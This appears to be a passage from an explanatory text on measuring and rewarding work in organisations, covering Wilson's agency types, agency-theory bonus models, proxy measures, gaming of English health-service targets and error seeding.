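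There are reasons to be cautious even about the gap between coping agencies and the rest. Causation could run the other way, because staff may find outcomes easier to see when the air is visibly improving. Two of the six questions were about the agency's priorities, so the types partly reflect what staff were trying to do as well as what anyone could observe. And since Fowler compared each state with the average, some states would count as having coping agencies even if every state measured its work well. The estimates may also be too large. By Fowler's reading, the same models imply that if another 1% of a state's population joined the Sierra Club, an environmental group, the index would fall by more than 1,100 points, on a scale that ends at 500.

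In a related article, *Measuring organization*, Fowler (2013) compared Wilson's typology with two others, again using air quality. Evan Ringquist's typology, which researchers used most, appeared to be the weakest, while Wilson's and James Lester's each had advantages over the other. One result in the dissertation suggests why formal structure may be a poor guide. Earlier researchers had expected good results from states with a "mini-EPA", a single-purpose agency modeled on the federal Environmental Protection Agency, but in Fowler's models the index fell 5 to 6 points less in those states than elsewhere.

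In *Institutionalizing Performance Management*, Hollandsworth (2021) asked whether the types predict how federal managers use performance information (data on an agency's work and its effects). A 2010 law had strengthened the requirement for agencies to set goals and measure progress, but some agencies did little more than file the reports. Hollandsworth used a 2017 government survey of federal managers, a smaller survey of 20 managers in 12 agencies, and interviews with 14 officials and experts.

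Following Wilson, Hollandsworth predicted that production agencies would use performance information the most and coping agencies the least. The types did help to explain differences between agencies, but craft agencies were especially likely to use the information for management decisions. A possible explanation is that craft managers may have little except the outcome to go on, whereas production managers who doubt the figures can observe the work. This explanation came after the result, so it needs to be tested on other agencies before anyone relies on it.

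Part of the design is also circular. Hollandsworth sorted agencies into types by asking managers about their use of output and outcome measures, so a finding that production agencies adopt more of these measures would be nearly true by definition. The surprising finding about craft agencies is less circular, because having a measure is different from using it to make decisions. The capacity to evaluate performance and a culture that gave people authority while holding them accountable were by far the strongest individual predictors in the statistical models, ahead of agency type.

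### Agencies that fit more than one type

Most agencies do several kinds of work, so one of Wilson's labels may not fit all of it. The Social Security Administration calculates retirement pensions, and a clerk can check whether a payment is correct to the dollar. It also decides whether applicants with chronic back pain are too disabled to work. Managers can see whether an examiner followed the steps, but often cannot establish whether the decision was right. Wilson treated the agency as a production agency in one respect and a procedural agency in another.

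An organization's type can also change, as an army's does when a war starts. Controls that worked in peacetime may then cause harm. An officer who earned promotion through perfect inspections may be poor at making decisions without instructions, and headquarters may keep demanding reports that take up time in battle. When peace returns, soldiers can no longer prove their methods by winning.

Classifying an agency is also difficult because the answer depends on which consequence counts as its outcome. If the Antitrust Division's outcome is a court victory, managers can see it, and the division is a craft agency. If the outcome is lower prices for consumers, managers would have to estimate what prices would have been without the case, and the division starts to look like a coping agency. Strictly speaking, the court victory is an output, and several of Wilson's examples of visible outcomes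 depend on treating a similarly early result as the outcome.

Fowler defends the scheme's flexibility by arguing that an agency's type depends heavily on how its leaders perceive their task. This would explain why state agencies that enforce the same law can fall into different types, just as the FBI, the Antitrust Division and a city police department all enforce laws but appear in three different cells of Wilson's table. But if leaders partly create an agency's type by choosing what to look at, the type cannot fully explain that choice.

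A label such as "coping agency" should therefore come with a date and a stated outcome. When only some of an agency's tasks are visible, managers should also expect staff to shift effort toward those tasks, and may need to protect time for work that produces no figures.

### Classifying an agency by its objectives

Resh and Cho's coding rule offers a practical way to start. Imagine a state agency for workplace safety with two objectives:

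- Inspect every building site within five working days of a report of serious danger.
- Reduce deaths on building sites by 10% within three years.

Whether inspectors arrive within five days depends almost entirely on the agency, so the first objective is observable by Resh and Cho's rule. The number of deaths also depends on employers, workers, the weather and the amount of construction, so reducing deaths is an unobservable objective, even though the state can count deaths quite accurately. As with the infection counts in England, the difficulty is telling how much of the result is due to the agency.

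Suppose 50 of the state's 100,000 building workers die in a year. If a recession then cuts the workforce to 90,000 and the work remains as dangerous, about 45 will die. The agency will have met its target of a 10% reduction without making any site safer.

The five-day objective describes an activity, and the agency could meet it in full while the problem the agency exists to solve got worse. Any such objective is worth setting aside before applying the rule. A tally that included it would rate half of the agency's objectives as observable, making the agency look easier to judge than it is. Without it, only the objective about deaths remains, so managers cannot see the agency's main outcome.

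The type then depends on how much of the inspectors' work managers can see. If supervisors sometimes go along on visits and compare the inspectors' notes with photographs of the site, the agency is procedural. If inspectors work alone and nobody checks their notes, it is a coping agency, and its managers will probably hear about a bad inspection only when a worker complains or a scaffold collapses.

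The agency still needs to find out separately whether inspections prevent deaths, which is Ouchi's question. It could choose some sites at random for extra visits and compare their injuries with those at similar sites. It would probably have to count serious injuries as well as deaths, because deaths are too rare to show a difference quickly. If the extra visits made no difference, the agency would have grounds to change what inspectors do on site before spending more money to get them there within five days.

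## Deciding whether to reward results: what agency theory predicts

Inspectors who work alone know how carefully they checked a scaffold, but their managers usually do not. Economists call this hidden action. The managers can pay a salary and spend money on monitoring the inspectors, or they can pay according to results, such as the number of accidents on the sites each inspector covers. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies delegated work, compares the costs of these two options.

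### Buying information or paying for results

If a principal can see what an agent does, the efficient contract pays for behavior. Eisenhardt explains in her 1989 review of the theory that a bonus for results would then only shift risk to the agent. Results depend partly on luck, and an employee usually finds that risk harder to bear than an employer does, because investors can spread their money over many companies while most people have only one job.

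If the principal cannot see the agent's behavior, the agent may do less than agreed, or something else entirely. A company scientist might spend working hours on a personal project, and the research may be too complex for management to notice. The company can pay for information about behavior through budgets, regular reports, extra supervisors and an active board of directors. A well-informed board can reward a chief executive for a sensible research project that happened to fail.

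Alternatively, the company can pay for results. The scientist then gains from doing what the company wants even when nobody is watching. But the pay will also depend on things outside the scientist's control, and a scientist who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept that uncertainty. The choice therefore depends on whether measuring behavior costs less than measuring results and compensating the scientist for the risk.

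Some information is useless for setting rewards, even if it is free. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the informativeness principle: an additional measure is valuable only if it reveals something about the agent's actions that the existing measures do not. Suppose that good locks make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes. An insurer should then make customers pay a fixed amount after a burglary, which gives them a reason to buy good locks. It should cover the rest of the loss, however large, because the size of the loss adds no information about the locks.

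A measure can also help by showing how much of a result was luck. In the earlier example of the workplace safety agency, deaths on building sites fell because of a recession. Managers who have employment figures will not credit the inspectors with that drop, even though the figures contain nothing about what the inspectors did.

### How large a bonus should be

Economists use a short model to work out how strongly pay should depend on results. An agent chooses an amount of effort *e* that nobody else can see. The result is

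*x* = *e* + noise

where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². The noise covers both luck and errors in measurement. The principal pays *a* + *bx*, where *a* is a fixed salary and *b* is the bonus rate, the share of each additional unit of result that the agent receives. Effort costs the agent *ce*²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the last. The number *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk, and the principal is assumed not to mind it.

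The best bonus rate follows in four steps.

1. **Value the job from the agent's side.** Pay averages *a* + *be* and has variance *b*²σ². If the noise follows a normal distribution and the agent's dislike of risk does not depend on wealth, the job is worth *a* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2 to the agent. The last term is the risk premium, the amount of certain pay the agent would give up to be rid of the risk.
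2. **Find the agent's effort.** The agent works harder until the bonus for another unit of effort, *b*, equals its cost, *ce*. Effort is therefore *e* = *b*/*c*.
3. **Add up what both sides gain.** The principal receives *e* on average and pays out *a* + *be*. The payment cancels out of the total, because one side gives it to the other. With *e* = *b*/*c*, the joint gain is *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2.
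4. **Choose the bonus rate that makes this gain largest.** Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rb*σ² = 0, and so

*b* = 1 / (1 + *rc*σ²)

The salary does not appear in this formula. It only divides the gain between the two sides.

If there is no noise, or the agent does not mind risk, the best bonus rate is 1 and the agent keeps the whole value of any extra effort. The rate falls as the noise grows. It also falls as *c* rises, because the agent then responds less to a bonus.

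The table uses *r* = 2 and *c* = 1. Its last column shows the most that the two sides should be willing to spend on observing effort directly. If the principal could see effort, a fixed wage for *e* = 1 would produce a joint gain of 0.5 with no risk for the agent, so observing effort is worth 0.5 minus the gain from the best bonus.

| Noise variance | Best bonus rate | Joint gain with that bonus | Most worth paying to observe effort |
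|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

With a variance of 0.5, the agent should keep half of each additional unit. With a variance of 50, the agent should keep only about 1%, and paying for results achieves almost nothing. A manager who kept the 50% rate at the higher variance would get half a unit of effort and would have to pay the agent a risk premium of 12.5.

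The contract in this model is linear, so pay rises with results at a constant rate, without targets or thresholds. Holmström explains why this can be reasonable. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target and reaches it by the 25th has a reason to delay the next sale until the 1st. With a constant commission, the reward for one more sale is the same all month. Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under certain assumptions, a linear contract is best when agents can watch their results build up and adjust their effort.

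The model wrongly implies that an agent with no bonus does no work. Most employees earn a fixed wage and still work, and they may do so because they enjoy the job, take pride in it or hope for promotion. The agent in the model also has only one task.

### When a job has several tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) changed both assumptions. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to shift time from curiosity, creative thinking and writing to the basic skills tested. A model with a single kind of effort cannot represent this disagreement, because it has no other task from which teachers could shift time.

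Suppose an agent willingly gives 10 units of effort without a bonus and divides them as the principal asks. The principal can measure task 1 but not task 2. The job needs both, so the value produced is the square root of *t*₁ × *t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the effort spent on each task. An even split produces √(5 × 5) = 5.

The principal now adds a bonus for task 1. The agent raises total effort by 20%, to 12 units, but puts all of it into task 1, because effort on task 2 earns nothing extra. The measured result more than doubles, from 5 to 12, while the value falls to √(12 × 0) = 0.

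This outcome depends on the assumption that the agent finds an hour of one task exactly as tiring as an hour of the other, so that even the smallest bonus for one task leads the agent to spend every hour on it. Holmström and Milgrom proved that, under this assumption, a fixed wage is the best linear contract for a job of this kind, even if the agent does not mind risk. A fixed wage remains best even when task 1 can be measured precisely, which would have justified a bonus rate of 1 in the one-task model.

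Holmström and Milgrom used this result to explain contracts for remodeling homes. Homeowners hate delays and could easily write in a penalty for finishing late, but few do. A contractor who faced such a penalty might hurry at the expense of courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to specify. Penalties for lateness are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and buyers can check its quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change their plans during the work, and each change would cancel the agreed deadline.

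Most real tasks compete less completely than this. A tired teacher may find it a relief to switch from grammar drills to a class discussion, and some drills may make the discussion better. For a job in which task 1 is measured perfectly, task 2 is not measured at all and the agent does some of both, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on task 1 becomes

*b*₁ = *B*₁ − *kB*₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of another unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2, and *k* is the amount by which effort on task 2 falls for each unit added to task 1. The bonus should equal the value of the extra work minus the value of the work it displaces. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit, the best bonus is 1 when nothing is displaced (*k* = 0), 0.5 when half a unit is displaced, and zero when a full unit is displaced. If effort on task 1 makes task 2 easier, *k* is negative and the bonus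 should be larger than 1.

A manager considering a bonus therefore needs to know what staff would stop doing to earn it. The manager cannot learn this from the accuracy of the measure. An inspector paid a bonus for each site visit can make more visits by spending less time on each one. Even if the agency counts visits perfectly, *k* may be close to 1.

Holmström suggests that something similar contributed to the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but it is much harder to monitor how strictly people follow safety rules. People under pressure can easily put off repairing a backup system, because a slight delay may seem to carry almost no risk. Holmström presents this as one likely cause among several, so we cannot tell from the accident how much the incentives mattered.

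### Other ways to protect the task nobody can measure

A principal can encourage work on a task that is hard to measure by rewarding whatever poor measure of it exists, or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. Holmström and Milgrom also considered changing the job itself. If one person does all the easily measured tasks and another does the rest, the principal can pay the first a large bonus for results without causing the other tasks to be neglected, and pay the second a salary. This works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmström and Milgrom point out that a factory worker on piece rates may always be able to trade care for speed, and the principal can't separate these by assigning the care to a different worker.

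Evidence from the electronics industry fits the theory fairly well. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied why some manufacturers sell through their own employees and others through independent representatives, who are paid by commission. In Holmström and Milgrom's account of this research, the best predictor of an in-house sales force was managers' difficulty in measuring each person's sales. The importance of work other than selling, such as promoting new products, also predicted it. The in-house salespeople earned fixed wages and, unlike the independent representatives, could not sell other companies' products.

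Even without a bonus, people who hope for promotion will try to impress whoever decides on it. Holmström warns that this can distort their work much as a bonus can, because some parts of a job are more visible than others. Doctors who all earn the same salary might still neglect work that their hospital's promotion committee never asks about. Holmström notes that promotion by seniority can reduce this pressure, although many people regard it as a failure to reward merit.

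### A test in 54 stores

Agency theory predicts when employers will pay for behavior and when they will pay for results. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested this on specialty stores in a suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area. The stores had less than 8,000 square feet of selling space and sold goods such as shoes, cameras, toys and cheese. Of the 95 stores Eisenhardt approached, 54 gave usable answers.

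Eisenhardt classed a fixed salary or hourly wage as behavior control, and pay that included any commission as outcome control. In every store that paid commission, it made up at least 30% of a salesperson's pay. Eisenhardt had four hypotheses about which stores would pay a salary. In the table, a larger *F* means stronger statistical evidence that a factor mattered.

| A store should be more likely to pay a salary if... | Measured by | *F* |
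|---|---|---|
| The selling job is easy to program | Less service, less time with each customer, shorter training | 27.8 |
| Managers can easily observe the staff | Smaller store, fewer employees, fewer salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 |
| Measuring each person's results is costly | Smaller chain, private or family ownership | 4.7 |
| Results are uncertain | More competitors, higher failure rates for that type of store | 3.6 |

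All four factors were related to pay in the predicted direction. Together they explained 49% of the variance in how stores paid their staff, and a model based on them classified 45 of the 54 stores correctly, or 83%. Simply guessing that every store paid a salary would have been right for 33 stores, or 61%. Programmability was the strongest predictor. Uncertainty was the weakest and was significant only at the lenient 10% level, although risk distinguishes agency theory from Ouchi's scheme.

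The result for programmability has another possible explanation. Eisenhardt measured programmability mainly by how much service salespeople gave. In a store where customers choose their own goods and staff only run the register, staff have little influence on sales, so a commission would make little sense even if nobody could observe them. Such stores may pay a salary for that reason rather than because the work is easy to prescribe.

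The 83% figure also probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because it describes the same stores that Eisenhardt used to build the model. The study shows what employers chose but doesn't show how well those choices worked. Eisenhardt's 1989 review notes that studies of this kind assume, without testing it, that principals and agents pick the most efficient contract.

For work with no visible results, the choice of setting matters most, because sales are easy to count and every store therefore belonged in the top row of Ouchi's table, where output control is possible. The study also left out clan control. Eisenhardt assumed that the salespeople did not share their employers' goals, because they changed jobs often, few could expect promotion, and the stores did not select them carefully. The study supports agency theory for choosing between a salary and a commission, but it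 does not test the theory when nothing is measurable.

### Do the two kinds of control replace each other?

Agency theory treats behavior control and output control as alternatives. A principal who can observe the work does not need to pay for results, and paying for results saves the cost of supervision. Eisenhardt found some support for this. Small chains, for which commissions were expensive to administer, tended to have stores where managers could supervise staff more closely.

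Ouchi and Maguire (1975) had reached a different conclusion in a study of employees at five levels of hierarchy. They found that the two kinds of control were independent and had different causes. Managers used behavior control when they understood how the work led to results and could therefore give instructions. They used output control when they had to provide legitimate evidence of performance. For example, a department head might know from watching the staff who was doing well, but still collect figures because headquarters would not accept a personal opinion.

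The two studies measured different things. Eisenhardt measured whether stores included commission in someone's pay, a yes-or-no choice that managers do not face when they decide how to monitor people. Eisenhardt also inferred the amount of supervision from the size of the store and its staff instead of recording it, and inferred the cost of commissions partly from the size of the chain. Small companies may have small stores, in which case the two measures would be correlated even if no manager had ever substituted one kind of control for the other.

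Ouchi and Maguire's finding seems the better guide to monitoring, and it is more consistent with Sihag and Rijsdijk's later conclusion that the controls strengthen each other. Eisenhardt's finding is more relevant to pay. If an organization collects a figure to satisfy people higher up, managers cannot assume that it helps them control the work, and they should be wary of attaching a bonus to it.

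### Why risky work often has strong incentives

The formula for the best bonus rate predicts weaker incentives where results are noisier. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed tests of this prediction and found little evidence for it.

| Studies of | Weaker incentives where risk was higher | No significant relationship | Stronger incentives where risk was higher |
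|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' pay | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers' share of the crop | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Decisions to franchise a store | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Franchising belongs in this comparison because franchisees keep most of what they earn, while managers of company-owned stores have weaker incentives. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernan-Gonzalez (2019) still described the evidence as scarce.

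Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty affects who makes the decisions. A construction company might have one project in Canada, where it has long experience, and another in Armenia, where it has little. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it gives the manager there detailed instructions, checks that the manager follows them and pays a salary with a small bonus. It does not know what the manager in Armenia should do, so it could check whether that manager is busy, but not whether the manager is doing the right things. It therefore leaves the decisions to the manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

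A simple version of the model shows when this is worthwhile. The manager can pursue one of two plans and knows which will earn more, but headquarters does not. The plans' profits are independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation σ. Headquarters can expect only the mean if it picks a plan itself, but expected profit is σ/√π (about 0.56σ) higher if the manager picks the better one. Managers also have slight preferences of their own, so they will choose the more profitable plan only if their pay depends on profit.

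Suppose it costs $2 million more to measure profit reliably than to check the manager's activity. In Canada, where σ is $1 million, letting the manager choose would add only about $0.56 million, so headquarters should give instructions. In Armenia, where σ is $10 million, it would add about $5.6 million, so headquarters should delegate the choice and pay for the result. The gain from choosing well also grows with the number of options, rising to about 0.85σ with three plans instead of two.

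This does not contradict the formula for the bonus rate, because "uncertainty" refers to two different things. In the linear contract, σ² is noise that makes the agent's effort harder to infer from the result, whereas in Prendergast's model the uncertainty is about which action is best. That is close to what Ouchi calls imperfect knowledge of the transformation process, and when results can be measured, the model and Ouchi's table lead to the same recommendation.

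Studies of franchising also provide indirect evidence for the part about monitoring. All eight that Prendergast lists found that companies franchise more often where a store is hard to check on, for example because it is far from headquarters or in a rural area. These studies support the idea that companies pay for results when they cannot observe the work, but they do not show that uncertainty about the right action makes the work hard to observe.

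Prendergast's argument depends on a reliable measure of the result, and its conclusion can reverse without one. A hospital that pays surgeons according to their patients' death rates gives them a reason to avoid risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice this with routine appendectomies, but much less easily with experimental surgery, where there are few standards for deciding whom to operate on. The measure is therefore least trustworthy where there is the most uncertainty about what to do, and the harm from rewarding it can outweigh the benefit of letting the surgeon choose.

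The popularity of stock options and profit shares in fast-changing industries is therefore a poor argument for rewarding results in safety work. Profit is a reasonable measure of what a company's owners want, but a year without an accident is a much weaker measure of how safe an organization is. Tying pay strongly to accident-free years would mostly reward luck.

### What to do when both signals are poor

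When neither behavior nor results provide a good signal, a principal has three options under agency theory: keep incentives weak, buy better information, or employ people who share the goal.

Weak incentives usually mean a salary with little or no bonus. In the example with two tasks, a salary kept the value at 5, while a bonus would have reduced it to zero. But the agent in that example gave 10 units of effort without a bonus and divided them as asked. An agent who gave only 2 units would produce a value of 1, which is still better than zero but may not justify the wage.

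The assumption that agents will divide their effort as asked is more fragile. Holmström and Milgrom's agent is indifferent between the tasks and so has no reason to refuse. In Prendergast's model, agents like some tasks slightly better than others, and those on a salary who are free to choose will pick their favorite. A salary removes one reason to neglect the unmeasured task but gives agents no reason to do it, so a salaried researcher who prefers work that leads to publications may still neglect dull but necessary checks.

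Information about effort is worth most when results are noisy, as the table of bonus rates shows. With a variance of 50, observing effort was worth up to 0.495, which is 99% of the work's maximum possible gain. Information can also improve a job that already pays a salary. The safety agency could send a second inspector to a random sample of sites and compare the two reports. This would cost more than counting visits, but a missed hazard is evidence of how the first inspector worked, and inspectors who do not know which sites the agency will choose cannot save their effort for those.

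Such checks help only if somebody knows what good work looks like. In the linear contract, more effort always produces a better result on average, so observing effort is enough. In the last cell of Ouchi's table, observing effort is not enough, and the money spent on checks might do more good if it went into finding out which practices work.

The remaining option is to reduce the conflict over goals. Eisenhardt's seventh proposition is that as the agent's goals come closer to the principal's, there is less reason to pay for results. If there is no conflict, the agent will do what the principal wants even when unobserved, and a salary protects the agent from risk without reducing effort. This corresponds to Ouchi's clan control. Eisenhardt recommends it especially where any kind of measurement is expensive, as in research and professional services, but warns that it takes a long time to put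 in place.

Agency theory helps less with this option than with the other two. It shows what an organization would gain from having people who share its goals, but it usually treats people's goals as given and does not explain how to find or develop such people. Hiring also involves hidden information. Eisenhardt's company scientist can claim expertise that the employer cannot judge, and an applicant can just as easily claim to care about safety. Until the employer can tell who shares its goals, small bonuses and independent checks are safer.

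## Choosing substitute measures when results are hidden

Even managers who pay a flat salary need some sign of how the work is going. When they cannot see the result, they usually track a proxy measure, which is something they expect to change along with the result. Exam scores stand in for what students have learned, and tests of an AI model's abilities stand in for the harm it might do. A hospital whose infection figures arrive too late to act on might track how much hand gel each ward uses.

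Three questions help in judging such a measure:

1. **Does it move with the real result?** The hospital can check whether wards that used more gel in past years had fewer infections, after allowing for how ill their patients were.
2. **Can staff change it without changing the result?** A nurse can use plenty of gel at the door and then touch a bed rail before handling a central line.
3. **Does it arrive in time to act on?** The hospital can count gel refills every week.

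A measure that has tracked results in the past may stop doing so once managers use it for control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart drew the law from Britain's failed attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply. In a hospital, hand gel use may have tracked infections for years because careful nurses used more gel. Once managers rank wards by gel use, careless wards have a reason to use more of it too, so the hospital needs to check the link again after staff learn about the ranking.

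### Measuring police work one neighborhood at a time

Wilson classed police departments as coping agencies in 1989. Four years later, in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993), he suggested how police chiefs might see some of what their officers achieve.

Wilson thought the search for a good city-wide measure was bound to fail because so much besides policing affects crime. More accurate statistics would still not show how much the police contributed. Departments therefore tend to use response times, arrest rates and clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police count as solved). These measure process, and Wilson warned that they "may or may not have any relationship" to crime or public order. For example, an officer who reaches a burgled house in four minutes instead of ten will usually still arrive after the burglar has left.

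Officers can also raise such figures without doing more good. *Performance Measures for the Criminal Justice System* (DiIulio, Alpert and colleagues, 1993), the collection that contains Wilson's essay, mentions FBI agents who padded their bank robbery statistics and federal drug agents who kept making small street purchases and arrests instead of attempting harder investigations that might fail.

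Wilson's alternative starts with what residents want, which is a safe and orderly neighborhood. The police would measure conditions in one small area before and after they tried something there:

1. **Sort the neighborhoods.** Some almost police themselves, and others have problems that no feasible effort will fix. The police should look for places where extra work could make a difference.
2. **Name the trouble.** It might be a bar with frequent fights or a building that its landlord lets drug dealers use.
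3. **State the remedy.** The police might take legal action against the landlord, or flood the area with patrols for a limited time.
4. **Measure the change.** They could track calls for help from that address, pay a resident to count suspected dealers on the street at set times, or telephone a random sample of residents before and after.

A small area helps because the police can affect a much larger share of what happens there. Suppose a program prevents 30 burglaries in a city that has 10,000 a year. The city's total falls by 0.3%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. If all 30 would have happened in one neighborhood that usually has 60 a year, burglaries there fall by half. The police also know when the program began, and because they named the problem in advance, they cannot pick whichever figure happened to improve.

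### What the neighborhood figures miss

A drop after the police act is not always due to the police. They are likely to choose a neighborhood after an unusually bad year, and the next year would often have been better anyway. As with the infection program in England, they need to compare the neighborhood with a similar one that did not have the program.

Crime may also move to nearby areas. Wilson acknowledged this in a note but argued that displacement is usually much less than 100%, because offenders may lack familiar cover elsewhere, fear rival gangs or be lazy. Evaluators can estimate displacement by also counting crimes in the surrounding streets.

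Suppose burglaries in the treated neighborhood fall from 60 to 30, while those in a similar neighborhood across the city fall by 10%. Without the program, the treated neighborhood would probably have had about 54, so the program removed about 24. Burglaries in the adjoining streets rose from 50 to 54, when a 10% fall would have left 45, so about nine of the 24 moved there. The program therefore reduced burglaries in the city by about 15, half the drop of 30 in the treated neighborhood's before-and-after figures. This calculation would still miss burglars who switched to stealing cars.

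Wilson left out fair play and civil behavior to keep the argument short, and thought that including them would not change it. That seems too quick, because officers might sacrifice both to improve the count. If they clear a street corner by harassing everyone who stands on it, a resident keeping the count will record an improvement. A chief who uses Wilson's measures should also ask residents how officers treat them. Calls for help also need careful interpretation, since people who come to trust the police may call more often even as the street gets safer.

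### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

In the English health service, the government attached serious consequences to a proxy. From 2001 it gave hospitals, and later other health organizations, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Newspapers published the ratings, and chief executives whose organizations failed the most important targets could lose their jobs.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. Response time was a reasonable proxy in some ways. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes Scottish research on people whose hearts had stopped. Only 6% of those an ambulance crew saw within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between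 8% and 10%. But *Prioritizing novel and existing ambulance performance measures through expert and lay consensus* points out that such cases make up less than 5% of ambulance work.

The target was set in 1996, but few services met it until the ratings covered them. The table uses Bevan and Hamblin's figures for about 31 services. Its last column shows how many services reached 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes in cities or 19 minutes in rural areas, a standard that carried less weight in the ratings.

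| Year | Services that met the eight-minute target | Services that met the standard for less urgent calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 13 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 18 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 13 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 11 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 7 |

The multitask model would predict the fall in the last column after 2002, although the standard for less urgent calls also changed during the final year.

Some of the improvement in the middle column was false. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. The number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and unusually few calls just after it. This pattern strongly suggests that staff had recorded late arrivals as on time.

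The definitions also left room for manipulation. Some services put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in category A and others more than 50%, and they disagreed about when to start timing responses. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues downgraded calls that an ambulance would reach late, but according to Bevan and Hamblin, inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

Some English hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff could be sure of seeing them within its four-hour limit. A hospital in Bristol met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. They argue that when an organization reports meeting a target,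 outsiders cannot tell whether all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or someone has hidden a failure.

### What the targets achieved

The targets seem to have improved response times as well as paperwork. Bevan and Hamblin cite the inspectors' estimate that the most dramatic corrections raised a service's reported performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20%. Wales and Scotland adopted the same eight-minute target without publishing star ratings, and their services continued to reach fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. These comparisons support the view that public embarrassment made English services faster, but they do not prove it. Embarrassment also gave those services more reason to reclassify calls or start the clock late, and the 6% estimate does not cover those practices.

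The evidence from hospitals is stronger. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour emergency target in all 155 English hospital trusts. They found that waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and found no evidence of the side effects critics had predicted. For planned treatment, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data.

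Deaths are a better check than waiting times because a clerk cannot easily alter them. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimates that the four-hour policy shortened affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them, so speed may not explain the whole benefit. Still, the policy seems to have improved the result that waiting times stood in for.

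A target can produce both real improvement and gaming, and the balance may shift over time. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examines four hospitals under a similar six-hour limit. The real gains came in roughly the first 18 months. Gaming grew later, partly because hospitals opened short-stay units where they could move patients who were about to exceed the limit. Nobody independently checked the times. An organization that introduces a target should therefore plan to audit it from the start and be prepared to change it after two or three years.

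### Creating something to observe

Managers don't have to rely on figures that the work already produces. They can also arrange events that show how well people do it.

In a covert test, a tester might try to carry a dummy weapon through airport security. The airport learns at once whether the screeners noticed, and the screeners can't save their effort for the test because they don't know which traveler is the tester. But testers can try only the tricks they think of. Bevan and Hood recommend making audits similarly unpredictable, and compare this to speed cameras whose locations drivers know without knowing which ones are switched on. They also favor random visits in person, since nursing home inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from a staff member.

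Near-miss reports describe events that could have caused harm but did not, such as a nurse noticing the wrong drug just before giving it. They help with rare accidents because near misses are much more common. In the earlier comparison of organizations with accident risks of 1% and 2% a year, it took about 295 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the safer one. Suppose that one near miss in 1,000 turns into an accident. The safer organization will then average about 10 near misses a year and the riskier one about 20. If near misses occur independently, the odds from a year with exactly 10 of them are

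(10/20)¹⁰ × e²⁰⁻¹⁰ ≈ 21.5

to 1 in favor of the safer organization. One year of near misses can therefore be as informative as three centuries without an accident.

This works only if people report what happens. If staff at the riskier organization report half of their near misses, it will also average 10 reports a year, and the two will look the same. A manager who rewards low numbers will get fewer reports without necessarily getting fewer near misses. Near-miss reports are therefore more useful for finding hazards than for ranking teams, and a sudden drop in them deserves investigation.

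In independent repetition, two people do the same job without seeing each other's work. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 faults in a set of safety documents, another finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first one's 24, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the faults, the total is about 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30. Together they found 28 different faults, so about two remain. But if both trained in the same place and overlook the same kinds of fault, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

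### Planting faults to estimate what reviewers miss

A manager can also add known faults to the work and count how many the reviewers find. Software engineers call this error seeding. For example, reviewers might find 15 of 20 planted faults, along with 30 real ones.

- The reviewers found 15/20, or 75%, of the planted faults.
- If they also found 75% of the real faults, there were 30/0.75 = 40 real faults.
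- They have found 30 of those, so about 10 remain.

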